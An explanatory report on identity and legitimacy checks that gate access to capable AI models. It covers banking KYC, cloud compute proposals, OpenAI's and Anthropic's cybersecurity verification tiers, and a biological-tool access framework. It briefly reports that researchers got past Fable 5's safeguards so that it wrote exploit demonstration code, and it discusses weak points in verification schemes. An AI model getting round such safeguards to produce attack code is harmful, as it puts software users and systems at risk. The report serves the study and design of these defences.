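# Know-your-customer checks for access to AI models: who grants approval, how long it lasts, where it is valid and what it costs

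## What know-your-customer checks are and how they came to AI models

A know-your-customer (KYC) check is a procedure a provider uses to establish who a customer is, what risk that customer poses, and whether either has changed. Banks developed these checks, and governments require banks to carry them out to guard against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Since 2025, some AI developers have adopted them, checking people and organisations before giving them access to their most capable models or relaxing the safeguards that normally block certain requests.

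The capabilities at stake are mainly in cybersecurity and biology. They are dual-use, meaning they can serve both protective and harmful work. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help maintainers fix them or attackers exploit them.

### How banks do it

US law gives banks a list of know-your-customer duties, which in practice form a sequence. The policy paper *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) summarised these duties and proposed applying the same method to AI.

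When a small trading company applies for a bank account, the bank first identifies the customer by recording the name, address and registration number the company gives. It then verifies these details against a source the applicant did not write, such as a company register or a passport.

A company acts through people, so the bank also looks for its beneficial owners. The US definition covers anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25 percent of it. If five siblings each own a fifth of the company, none of them reaches 25 percent, so the bank has to find out which of them runs it.

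Once the bank has the names, it rates the customer's risk. A customer with a high rating goes through "enhanced due diligence", a closer inquiry with more documents. After the account is open, the bank monitors its transactions and reports suspicious activity to the government. It also asks for new documents at intervals that depend on the risk rating, or after an event such as a change of owner, so that it can compare transactions with an up-to-date description of the customer.

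According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money into smaller amounts across days or accounts. This is known as structuring, and Congress later made it a crime. Other customers used shell companies to hide their identities. Anyone who designs a check for AI should expect some customers to stay just under the threshold that triggers it and others to apply through a respectable front.

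### Checks on buyers of computing power

In the AI industry, KYC covers both customers who rent computing power, or "compute", and customers who use a finished model. A customer who rents chips from a cloud company may use them to train its own model. The cloud company knows how many chips the customer used and for how long, but often very little about what ran on them. A customer who uses a finished model sends requests to a model that someone else has trained, and the developer's systems can inspect each request and refuse it.

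The first KYC proposals in AI were for compute. Egan and Heim wanted the US government to require compute providers to run KYC checks, but only on customers who bought more than a set total of arithmetic operations. They suggested starting at roughly the number used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the leading models of 2023. At the time, that threshold would have covered a handful of models.

The provider would have collected proof of incorporation and lists of directors and board members from those few customers. It would also have recorded the full name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government identification number for key personnel and every beneficial owner. The customer would have said in general terms what the computing power was for. The provider would then have watched for activity that did not match what the customer had said, such as use that looked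 like training when the customer had mentioned only running an existing model. It would also have reported customers who fitted a government-defined "high-risk" profile.

Egan and Heim acknowledged that a customer's stated purpose is the hardest part to verify. Anyone can look up a company's owners in a register, but nobody can easily confirm what the company is doing on rented chips, and some cloud services make it technically impossible for the provider to see the customer's data.

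In January 2024 the US Commerce Department published its own proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It was much broader than the Egan and Heim scheme but much shallower. It would have applied to cloud infrastructure accounts of any size, including free trials. Providers would have collected each customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers, and the IP addresses from which the customer used the account. The Bureau left out national identification numbers because it considered collecting them unduly burdensome and unnecessary. The proposal also covered beneficial owners, with the same 25 percent threshold.

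The proposal would have required providers to verify identity only for foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, because the presidential order behind it concerned foreign attackers. This looks like a serious gap, because providers would have had to sort foreign from American customers using unverified details, so a foreign attacker who gave a plausible American name and address might never have reached the verification step. The Bureau evidently saw the problem, since it asked the public whether the proposed data would let providers tell the two groups apart. A separate part of the rule would have made cloud companies report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could assist cyberattacks.

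The proposal stalled. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed and not enacted in March 2025. In June 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) wrote that cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, noted that both the Trump and the Biden administrations had proposed KYC for the cloud.

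An export control took its place on 19 November 2026. Until then, as the law firm Wiley Rein explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), US rules restricted the shipping of advanced chips to certain countries but did not stop a data centre elsewhere from renting the same chips to customers there. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster advised data centre operators to review their customer due diligence. But the rule depends on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters, which is far narrower than the identity of every account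 holder.

These measures do not cover people who only use a finished model, such as someone who asks a commercial model to write attack code without buying chips or training a model. Egan and Heim excluded running models from their scope, and the Commerce proposal concerned the rental of infrastructure.

### Checks on users of finished models

Developers adopted these checks because their safeguards could not always distinguish legitimate requests from harmful ones. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which launched OpenAI's programme for security work, gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may be a programmer who intends to repair the flaws, or someone who has copied another company's code and wants a way in. A filter based only on the wording has to refuse both or serve both. Asking the user for an explanation helps little, since an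 attacker can easily invent a good one. OpenAI acknowledged that restrictions had caused friction for people doing honest work.

The argument applies only to some requests, as the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* shows fairly clearly. Anthropic sorted the requests it blocked into two groups. "Prohibited use" covered activities with little or no defensive application, such as writing ransomware or extracting data in bulk. The request alone is enough to decide these cases, and no approval lifted the block. "High risk dual use" covered work that professional testers do every day, such as exploiting a vulnerability or building offensive security tools. Users could apply to have the block removed only for this second group. A KYC check is therefore useful for requests that fall between everyday programming, which needs no approval, and activities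 that a developer won't allow for anyone.

Even if the text of a request is insufficient evidence, it doesn't follow that knowing the sender's identity makes up the difference. A known person can still have bad intentions, or someone else may have stolen their account. OpenAI seems to accept this, since approved users remain bound by its usage policies. Another reason it gave for acting early was that other developers would soon have capable models too, including "open-weight" ones that anyone can download and run, and it wanted defenders to have the tools first.

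The checks arrived within about a year. In April 2025 OpenAI announced a process called Verified Organization. *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* (Gülen, 2025) reported that some future models would be open only to organisations that completed it. The main requirement was a government-issued ID, and OpenAI limited the use of the same ID for more than one organisation, according to *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (Biometric Update, 2025).

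OpenAI followed with Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot launched alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was a full trusted access programme, because OpenAI tied approval to one kind of sensitive work, cybersecurity, and offered approved users enhanced capabilities for it.

In April 2026 the two leading developers took rather different approaches to access, within days of each other. Anthropic gave its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). It then released a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to everyone, with automatic blocks on risky security requests. Professionals whose requests were blocked could apply to a new Cyber Verification Program, as Campus Technology reported that month (*Anthropic Launches Opus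 4.7 AI Model*, 2026). Anthropic presented the Opus 4.7 release as a trial of the safeguards and a step towards releasing models as strong as Mythos broadly.

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant more permissive towards vetted users, and planned to extend trusted access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them.

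That spring Anthropic also began asking some ordinary users, not just security professionals, for identification. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* mentions prompts for certain capabilities and for routine integrity checks. By June, Anthropic had suspended access to a newly launched Mythos model after US government officials raised security concerns, as PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks* reported. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic replaced the single level of its Cyber Verification Program with three levels.

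### Four questions inside one check

The label "verified" covers four separate questions about a user's access: who grants approval, how long it lasts, where it is valid and what it costs. A provider can get any one of them right while getting another wrong. The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as of 6 October 2026, address all four, as the case of one applicant can illustrate. She is an independent researcher who looks for flaws in open-source software and wants Claude to help her confirm that a suspected flaw is real.

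Identity proofing establishes that an applicant is a particular real person or a registered organisation. A researcher applying to Anthropic shows a physical government ID to a camera and may have to take a live selfie. If the selfie matches the ID, Anthropic has good reason to think that she is the person pictured on it. The check does not show what she does for a living.

Identity proofing is still useful on its own because it makes a ban harder to evade. Someone who loses an anonymous account can open another within minutes. OpenAI lets an individual verify only one account or organisation, and warns that several attempts may lead to blocked access (*API Organization Verification*).

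Identity proofing happens once, while authentication checks at each sign-in that the user is the person the provider approved. If a researcher protects her account with only a password, a thief who obtains it can use her approved access. Anthropic therefore requires multi-factor authentication, which adds a second proof besides the password. OpenAI has gone further for individual members of its own programme. From 1 September 2026, they must sign in with a passkey tied to a physical device or return to the standard level of model access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

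In a legitimacy check, the provider establishes that the applicant has a lawful professional reason for wanting access. A security researcher, for example, describes her work and how she will use Claude. Egan and Heim found this kind of evidence hard to verify for computing power, and it is weaker than a passport because she writes it herself. Knowing her name helps a little because a reviewer can look for security flaws she has reported, though a beginner with honest intentions will have no such record.

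Approval places her in an access tier, which determines the models and tasks she can use and on what conditions. As an individual, she can apply only for Defense Access, the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers. It includes analysing malicious software and confirming vulnerabilities, which is enough for her project. Anthropic reserves the development of exploits, working code that uses a flaw to break into a system, for a tier open only to organisations. Claude could therefore refuse to help her develop one even if she is who she claims to be, her account is well protected and her purpose is honest. She would also need further approval to test software for paying clients.

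OpenAI's 2025 organisation verification mostly checked who the customer was, and the company now tells customers that verification is only "one part of access eligibility". The distinction between identity and the other parts of eligibility matters to anyone designing a scheme, partly because they go out of date at such different speeds. A researcher will be the same person in ten years, but she may change jobs next month, her account could be stolen this afternoon, and the tasks her access tier should include may change as soon as the developer releases a stronger model.

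## Deciding which models and users need a check

Every check takes up the applicant's time, requires their personal data and uses the developer's staff hours, so the developer has to decide who should face one. It could check every user, only those who use its strongest models, or only those who ask for particular dual-use capabilities.

### Everyone, the strongest models or particular requests

Checking everyone is the simplest rule to state, and users can't avoid it by switching to a weaker model or rewording a request. The most prominent recent US proposal for such a rule is the GUARD Act, a bill on chatbots and minors that aims to protect children rather than computer networks. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved it on 30 April 2026, according to the law firm Covington. The Record reported that the bill would require all users to verify their age. According to Biometric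 Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids*, companies would have to freeze existing accounts until users supplied proof of age, such as a government ID, and could not rely on a typed-in birth date. NetChoice, a technology industry group, told Roll Call that the bill would force companies to accumulate sensitive documents that criminals would want to steal.

Universal checks seem to offer too little protection against cyberattacks or biological weapons to justify the burden on users. Proof of age does not stop an adult attacker, and fuller identity checks would mostly affect people who never ask for anything risky.

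A developer can instead check only the users of its strongest models, as Anthropic did with its Mythos models. The provider always knows which model a customer is using, so it doesn't have to judge individual requests. The rule also covers dangerous abilities that nobody has yet thought to test for. But a model's name can be a poor guide to its risk. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both ran on the same underlying model, and the difference was that Fable had much stronger safeguards.

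"Strongest" also needs a definition that will last. Egan and Heim defined it by the amount of computing power used. The Secure AI Act, a Senate bill of July 2026, would define it by capability. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the bill would cover any model that performs well on tasks posing serious risks to security or public health, or that someone could modify to do so. A board would revise the tests over time. Capability tests are harder to administer than a compute threshold, but they correspond more closely to the danger.

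The third choice is to check only people who ask for particular capabilities, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in their security programmes. Most users never have to pass a check, but the approach depends entirely on classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block the risky ones. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

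The width of that margin determines how many people need a check. Suppose 100,000 programmers use a model in a month and 100 of them mean harm. If the developer widens the margin so that it blocks 2 percent of honest users instead of 1 percent, about 1,000 more honest people must apply for approval or go without, even though the developer may never have formally decided to check them.

Checking by capability looks like the best of these choices for a public model with good classifiers. When a developer offers a version with most safeguards removed, few other protections remain, so it makes sense to check every user. Anthropic's arrangement in June 2026 roughly combined the two approaches.

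### Tiers for biological tools

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published a more systematic scheme for biology in January 2026. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) covers AI tools trained on biological data, such as those that design proteins or predict how a virus will behave. It considers each tool's risk level together with the type of access. Users may be able to download the full model, or only to send it inputs through an application programming interface (API) while it runs on the host's computers.

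| Risk of tool | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2. Low | General model of proteins or genomes, not validated by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3. Medium | Designs variants of a common gene therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
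| 4. High | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason for access |

Above the lowest level, API access lowers the requirement by one step. An API host can watch for odd patterns of use, screen requests and refuse to answer. Someone who has downloaded the whole model can remove its safeguards and pass it on, and a developer can't take back a model it has released openly.

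Each level adds checks to those of the level before. For example, a doctoral student who works on gene therapy might want the medium-risk tool in the table. To use it through an API, she needs a working email address or phone number and a connection to a relevant institution, which a university email address would show. To download it, she also has to give stronger proof of her identity, such as a video call or a government ID, and show that she belongs to the scientific community, for which publications or conference papers would be enough. If the tool were high-risk, the developer would also review her project plans, perhaps by reading a grant document or contacting a colleague who knew about the work.

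Carter and Butchello suggest that developers place a tool at a higher level if it learned from new experimental data, can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms. But they acknowledge that there is no established practice for assigning levels and that many developers lack the expertise for a full risk assessment. Two laboratories could reasonably place the same tool at levels 2 and 3. Someone using the tool through an API would be checked at level 3 but not at level 2, so the choice of level probably matters more than the details of the checks.

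Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried that tests of legitimacy favour well-funded, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. The framework therefore lets an applicant without the usual evidence give a "reasonable explanation". This is fairer to the applicant, but an explanation is also the easiest evidence for an impostor to produce, a tension that any scheme of this kind will share. One interviewee wanted a person, not an automated system, to make decisions about such applicants.

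### Giving defenders an advantage

In cybersecurity, a developer that looks only at how dangerous a capability is may withhold it from the defenders who most need it. While they wait, attackers may steal a model, build their own or use a slightly weaker open one. "Differential access" is a strategy for avoiding this by shaping access in defenders' favour. The developer considers what the model can do, its own goals as a developer, and which defenders could help.

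The strategy has three tiers, which shade into one another:

- Under "Promote Access", for lower-risk capabilities, the developer releases the model widely and may subsidise defenders who would otherwise be slow to adopt it.
- Under "Manage Access", for medium-risk ones, it uses KYC checks and detailed controls on what each user can do. It gives priority to defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers.
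- Under "Deny by Default", for the highest-risk ones, only a few thoroughly vetted defenders get in, and the developer monitors them continuously. At the extreme, only the developer and governments have access.

A defender's place in the queue depends on how securely it can handle the capability and how much others depend on its services. A large cybersecurity company does well on both. A small hospital with no security team is a harder case, because an attack on it could kill patients but it may not be able to protect its own account. One solution is for a trusted operator, possibly a government, to keep the model to itself, test the hospital's network with permission and give the hospital the results. This requires checking one operator instead of hundreds of hospitals.

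Another scheme under this strategy would give many independent security researchers monitored access to exploit generation so that they could improve open-source software. Anthropic's October 2026 rules are stricter because they reserve exploit development for organisations.

The NTI framework tests whether a user is legitimate, and a small laboratory can pass on the same terms as a large one. Differential access also ranks legitimate users against each other. Ranking makes sense when a developer can support only a few users, but it gives those ranked lowest more reason to ask how it works. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers, and asks who sets them, by what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they end up on the wrong side of them.

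### The US order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to a model based on the user's nationality, and the general public lost access to it for nearly three weeks.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

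At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it, effective immediately, to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The department threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that a control covering such staff might exclude some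 of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers that night because it could not block only foreigners. It later wrote that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Its later tests supported the claim about other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models it tested, so the claim is fairly easy to check.

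The first relaxation came on 26 June, when a second letter from Lutnick, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign staff also regained access. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), and Lutnick reserved the right to change it at any time. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable.

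The government withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

An access rule can depend only on attributes that the provider has already verified. Anthropic had no dependable record of its users' nationality, so a ban on foreigners in practice barred everyone.

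Collecting passports would not have fully solved this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the definition of a foreign national behind the order excluded lawful US residents as well as citizens, so a French engineer living in Boston on a green card was free to use Fable. The definition also included organisations incorporated abroad. Company accounts are even harder to check, because Anthropic may know which company sent a request but not which employee typed it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that foreign staff might reach a restricted model indirectly, through an internal tool or an automated agent.

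The letter of 26 June avoided these problems. Anthropic could match a list of organisations against its customers, and because the exemption included the organisations' foreign employees, nobody had to sort their staff by nationality. A regulator that needs a new attribute should give providers time to collect it and say what happens to users in the meantime. The alternative is for providers to record everyone's nationality in advance in case a regulator asks for it, which amounts to checking every user.

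### What the law requires in late 2026

US developers who check the users of finished models mostly do so by choice. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to powerful models, and it authorises no mandatory licensing or permits (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Developers may also give early access to "trusted partners", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The framework was still not public on 9 September, when a coalition asked President Trump to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026), so it was hard for outsiders to judge how this would work. At the end of September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a further voluntary commitment,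 which focuses on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Congress is considering several stronger bills. The Secure AI Act would make developers give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release or face fines of at least $100,000 a day. It would not require them to check customers, and King & Spalding thought it unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier models. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

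Export law is the exception, since the June letter took effect with no new statute and no public consultation. Its legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the cloud was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Harvard Law Review similarly points out that a person who sends a prompt to Fable never sees its code or its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The government could answer that a customer who asks enough questions can use the replies to train a copy. Rozenshtein found the export-control framework at least plausible, but noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would be odd if Commerce already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on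 23 June. A developer would be unwise to assume that Commerce won't impose controls this way again.

The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate general-purpose models and demand access to them. RUSI contrasted these published powers with the classified threshold in the US order. But the EU powers cover a regulator's access to models, not the screening of customers. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to customer screening because it lists limiting access to vetted users as an example of a safety measure.

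China comes closest to checking everyone. Its rules on "deep synthesis", which cover AI-generated text, images and audio, took effect in January 2023. They require providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number or identity card number.

### Models that anyone can download

All of these checks apply to hosted models, which run on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. An attacker can avoid the checks by downloading an open-weight model and running it privately. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *The Fable Fiasco* that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. A downloaded copy lacks the rough chokepoint that a hosted model has in its servers.

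The June case strengthens this objection. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had in the Amazon report and produce the same demonstration of an exploit. For the reported findings, even a perfectly enforced nationality rule would have kept very little from a foreign attacker. But those findings involved fairly routine work. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and Kimi's ability to reproduce the Amazon findings doesn't show that it is as capable as Mythos 5.

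The usual reply is that restriction gives defenders time to use the leading hosted models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. RUSI's account suggests that this time may be short. It wrote that some open models were closing in on the leading ones in cybersecurity tests, although closed models kept an advantage in the most difficult exploitation work. It also doubted the evidence behind the common claim that open models are only months behind.

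Suppose the lead in some capability is 26 weeks. If a hospital's security supplier waits 4 weeks for approval and takes another 8 to put the model to work, it has 14 weeks to fix things before attackers catch up. With a 12-week lead, it has no time left. So as the lead shrinks, quick approval for defenders becomes about as important as keeping attackers out.

A narrow gap is also a reason to keep the list of restricted capabilities short and review it often. Once a freely available model can do a task equally well, a check on that task mainly inconveniences honest users. Anthropic has proposed judging how serious a bypass is by how far it takes someone beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already offer. A developer could apply the same test to each capability it restricts.

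How long restrictions stay useful may well differ between fields. Carter and Butchello describe data as a key bottleneck for biological tools, especially for work on pathogens. If a tool depends on data from new laboratory experiments, and its developer keeps that data private, a rival can't simply download what it needs to build a copy. Restrictions on such a tool could stay useful for considerably longer than restrictions on tools that find software flaws.

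## Verifying who an applicant is and what the access is for

No document shows in advance what an applicant will do with a model, so the programmes that Anthropic and OpenAI were running in early December 2026 required several kinds of partial evidence. Riskier access usually required more of it.

### The steps of an application

If the security manager of a water company wants Claude to help her team analyse malicious software, she may not be able to apply herself. Anthropic takes one application per organisation, and an owner or administrator of the organisation's account has to submit it. At OpenAI, any employee can start an application, but an administrator must approve and send it.

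This is a rough test of authority. An administrator controls the company's account with the developer, but someone could open an account in a company's name without the company knowing. Anthropic reduces this risk by telling organisations to apply from an address on their own email domain. Whoever signs OpenAI's form declares that they have authority to sign for the customer and have obtained the necessary internal approvals. OpenAI can't easily check this declaration, but it can end the access if it turns out to be false.

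The applicant then proves who she is. Both developers send organisations to Persona, an identity verification company. Anthropic accepts a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card from most countries, and may also ask for a live selfie. It refuses scans, photocopies, digital driving licences, student cards and employee badges. Presumably it refuses scans because a criminal can buy a scan of a stranger's passport more easily than he can produce the document and a matching face. Even a genuine passport doesn't show what the applicant will use the access for.

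For an organisation, Anthropic also asks for the legal name, address and business registration number. OpenAI calls its version of this check Know Your Business. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona emails the contact named on the form, and OpenAI runs its own eligibility checks once the company replies. A match in the register proves that the company exists but doesn't show what it does, and shell companies have registration numbers too. A bank would also look for the beneficial owners, but Anthropic's list of details to have ready doesn't include them.

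Next, the applicant describes her team's work and how it will use the model. The description proves very little at the time, but the developer can later compare it with what the team actually does. For this reason, Anthropic requires everyone in its cybersecurity programme to let it retain their data, except organisations that already have an exemption.

Applicants for riskier access also supply professional evidence, such as certificates. Organisations must state that they have security controls, and all applicants accept the programme's terms.

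After approval, an administrator usually still has to turn the access on. In most of Anthropic's products for organisations, the administrator must assign the approval to particular roles or workspaces. OpenAI leaves its relaxed safeguards off until an administrator turns them on for chosen users or projects, and users of its coding tool Codex must also switch them on before making a request. This keeps the access away from employees who don't need it. Anthropic's cheaper Team plan has no such control, so if the water company has 60 people on that plan and four of them work in security, all 60 get the access.

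By then the developer has checked the company and the person who applied, but not the other employees. The company's administrator can add them without a new application, so the employer vets most users in an approved organisation.

### Anthropic's three tiers

The current rules of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program date from 6 October 2026, and Anthropic has since added its newest restricted model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to every tier. The rules refer to penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses) and red teams (groups that play the attacker, often against their own employer).

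| Tier | Main permitted work | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations; one for an individual | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, developing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer because of demand |
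| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent.

Defense Access requires little evidence. Individuals prove their identity, describe their work and accept the terms. Organisations go through the business check and attest to a few security controls. Neither has to show a certificate or past work. Yet the tier includes Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's most capable model for cybersecurity, with safeguards set for defensive tasks.

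There is a reasonable case for this, since defenders are numerous, many have no formal credentials, and a quick answer helps them a lot. But an attacker also needs to confirm that a vulnerability is real before using it, so the tier relies heavily on the safeguards that stay in place and on Anthropic's monitoring after approval.

Red Team Access requires much more, and the evidence depends on the kind of applicant:

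- A testing firm needs one of four things in its own name. It can show a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws, or authority to assign entries in that catalogue. Full membership of FIRST, an association of incident response teams, also counts, as does a testing accreditation such as CREST or the British government's CHECK.
- A smaller firm with none of these must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services and employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates. It also needs a redacted contract document, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.
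- An in-house red team names its leader and gives its approximate size, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. It proves its skill through certificates, public work or a redacted test report. Its organisation must also show that it has a security programme, for instance through an audit report or a paid bug bounty programme (which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for at least 12 months.

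Government red teams follow nearly the same rules as in-house ones but don't have to prove that a security programme exists. Companies that run critical infrastructure need a listing in their sector's registry as well.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OSCP or a similar certificate | The holder passed an exam in breaking into systems | What the holder intends to do |
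| CREST or CHECK accreditation | An outside body assessed the firm's testing | Whether a particular test has the owner's permission |
| Recent CVE credit | The firm found and reported a real flaw | Whether it reports everything it finds |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or SOC 2 Type II report | An auditor examined how the organisation manages security | What its red team does with its tools |
| Redacted test report or client reference | The firm has probably done real work | Whether the document is genuine and the client independent |

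A certificate such as OSCP shows that an applicant can break into systems, which, taken alone, suggests the applicant is more dangerous. Requiring one probably still helps, because it keeps out unskilled people, whom the model might help most, and because a certified tester has a career to lose.

The CVE credit comes closest to evidence of intent, because the firm reported a flaw that it could have kept or sold. But the check requires only one credit, and an attacker could report a minor flaw to get it. A credit will also become weaker evidence of a firm's skill as models make flaws easier to find.

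Anthropic wants links that its reviewers can check, such as a link to an entry in a public registry or on the certificate issuer's page. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. An entry in the issuer's directory is harder to fake than a PDF certificate, because anyone can edit the name on a PDF but a forger would need access to the directory to change the entry.

The required security controls address a different problem, the theft of an honest team's access. For Defense Access, an organisation attests that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends to identify its account. Anyone who copies the key can use it, so replacing it weekly limits how long a stolen key works.

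On 15 December 2026, the Defense Access rules will start requiring organisations to use phishing-resistant authentication, which leaves a fake sign-in page with nothing reusable to capture. Organisations will also no longer be able to use API keys. Anthropic recommends replacing the keys with workload identity federation, in which a program proves which system it is running on and receives a temporary credential.

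For Red Team Access, organisations need phishing-resistant authentication. They also attest to having company email accounts, devices they control, limits on outgoing network connections, and background checks. Specialized Access adds managed devices with malware protection, and single sign-on, which lets the organisation manage all staff logins in one place.

Anthropic's systems enforce some of these controls. In the Claude Console, its site for API customers, a workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements. For Red Team Access, the Console requires administrators to turn off API keys, although the attestation covers only replacing them weekly. Anthropic can't confirm from a settings page that a company screened its staff, so it mostly has to rely on the company's statement about background checks.

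An organisation can exceed the caps on users by accident, because every administrator in the Console counts towards them. A firm with 70 testers and 8 administrators who do no testing has 78 users, three over the Red Team limit of 75. All its workspaces lose access until it gets back to 75. The firm can fill vacant places without reapplying, but only with people from the team it named in its application.

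Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. The applicant has to show that it is authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems or transfers between banks. A company doesn't qualify just because it operates a power grid. The applicant must also list the work it can't do with Red Team Access. Asking for this list before granting a higher tier would be useful in any scheme, because the developer could compare it with its own record of blocked requests.

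### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red

As of early December 2026, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for work such as malware analysis, incident response, code review and checking that patches work. Daybreak Red is for advanced authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. Individuals can apply only for Blue, though a few have Red as an exception.

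The tiers also differ in the models they cover. Blue reduces refusals on some general models, but users need Red to get fewer refusals on the newest, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Organisations with Red can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model, but they need another approval for its successor, GPT-6 Cyber.

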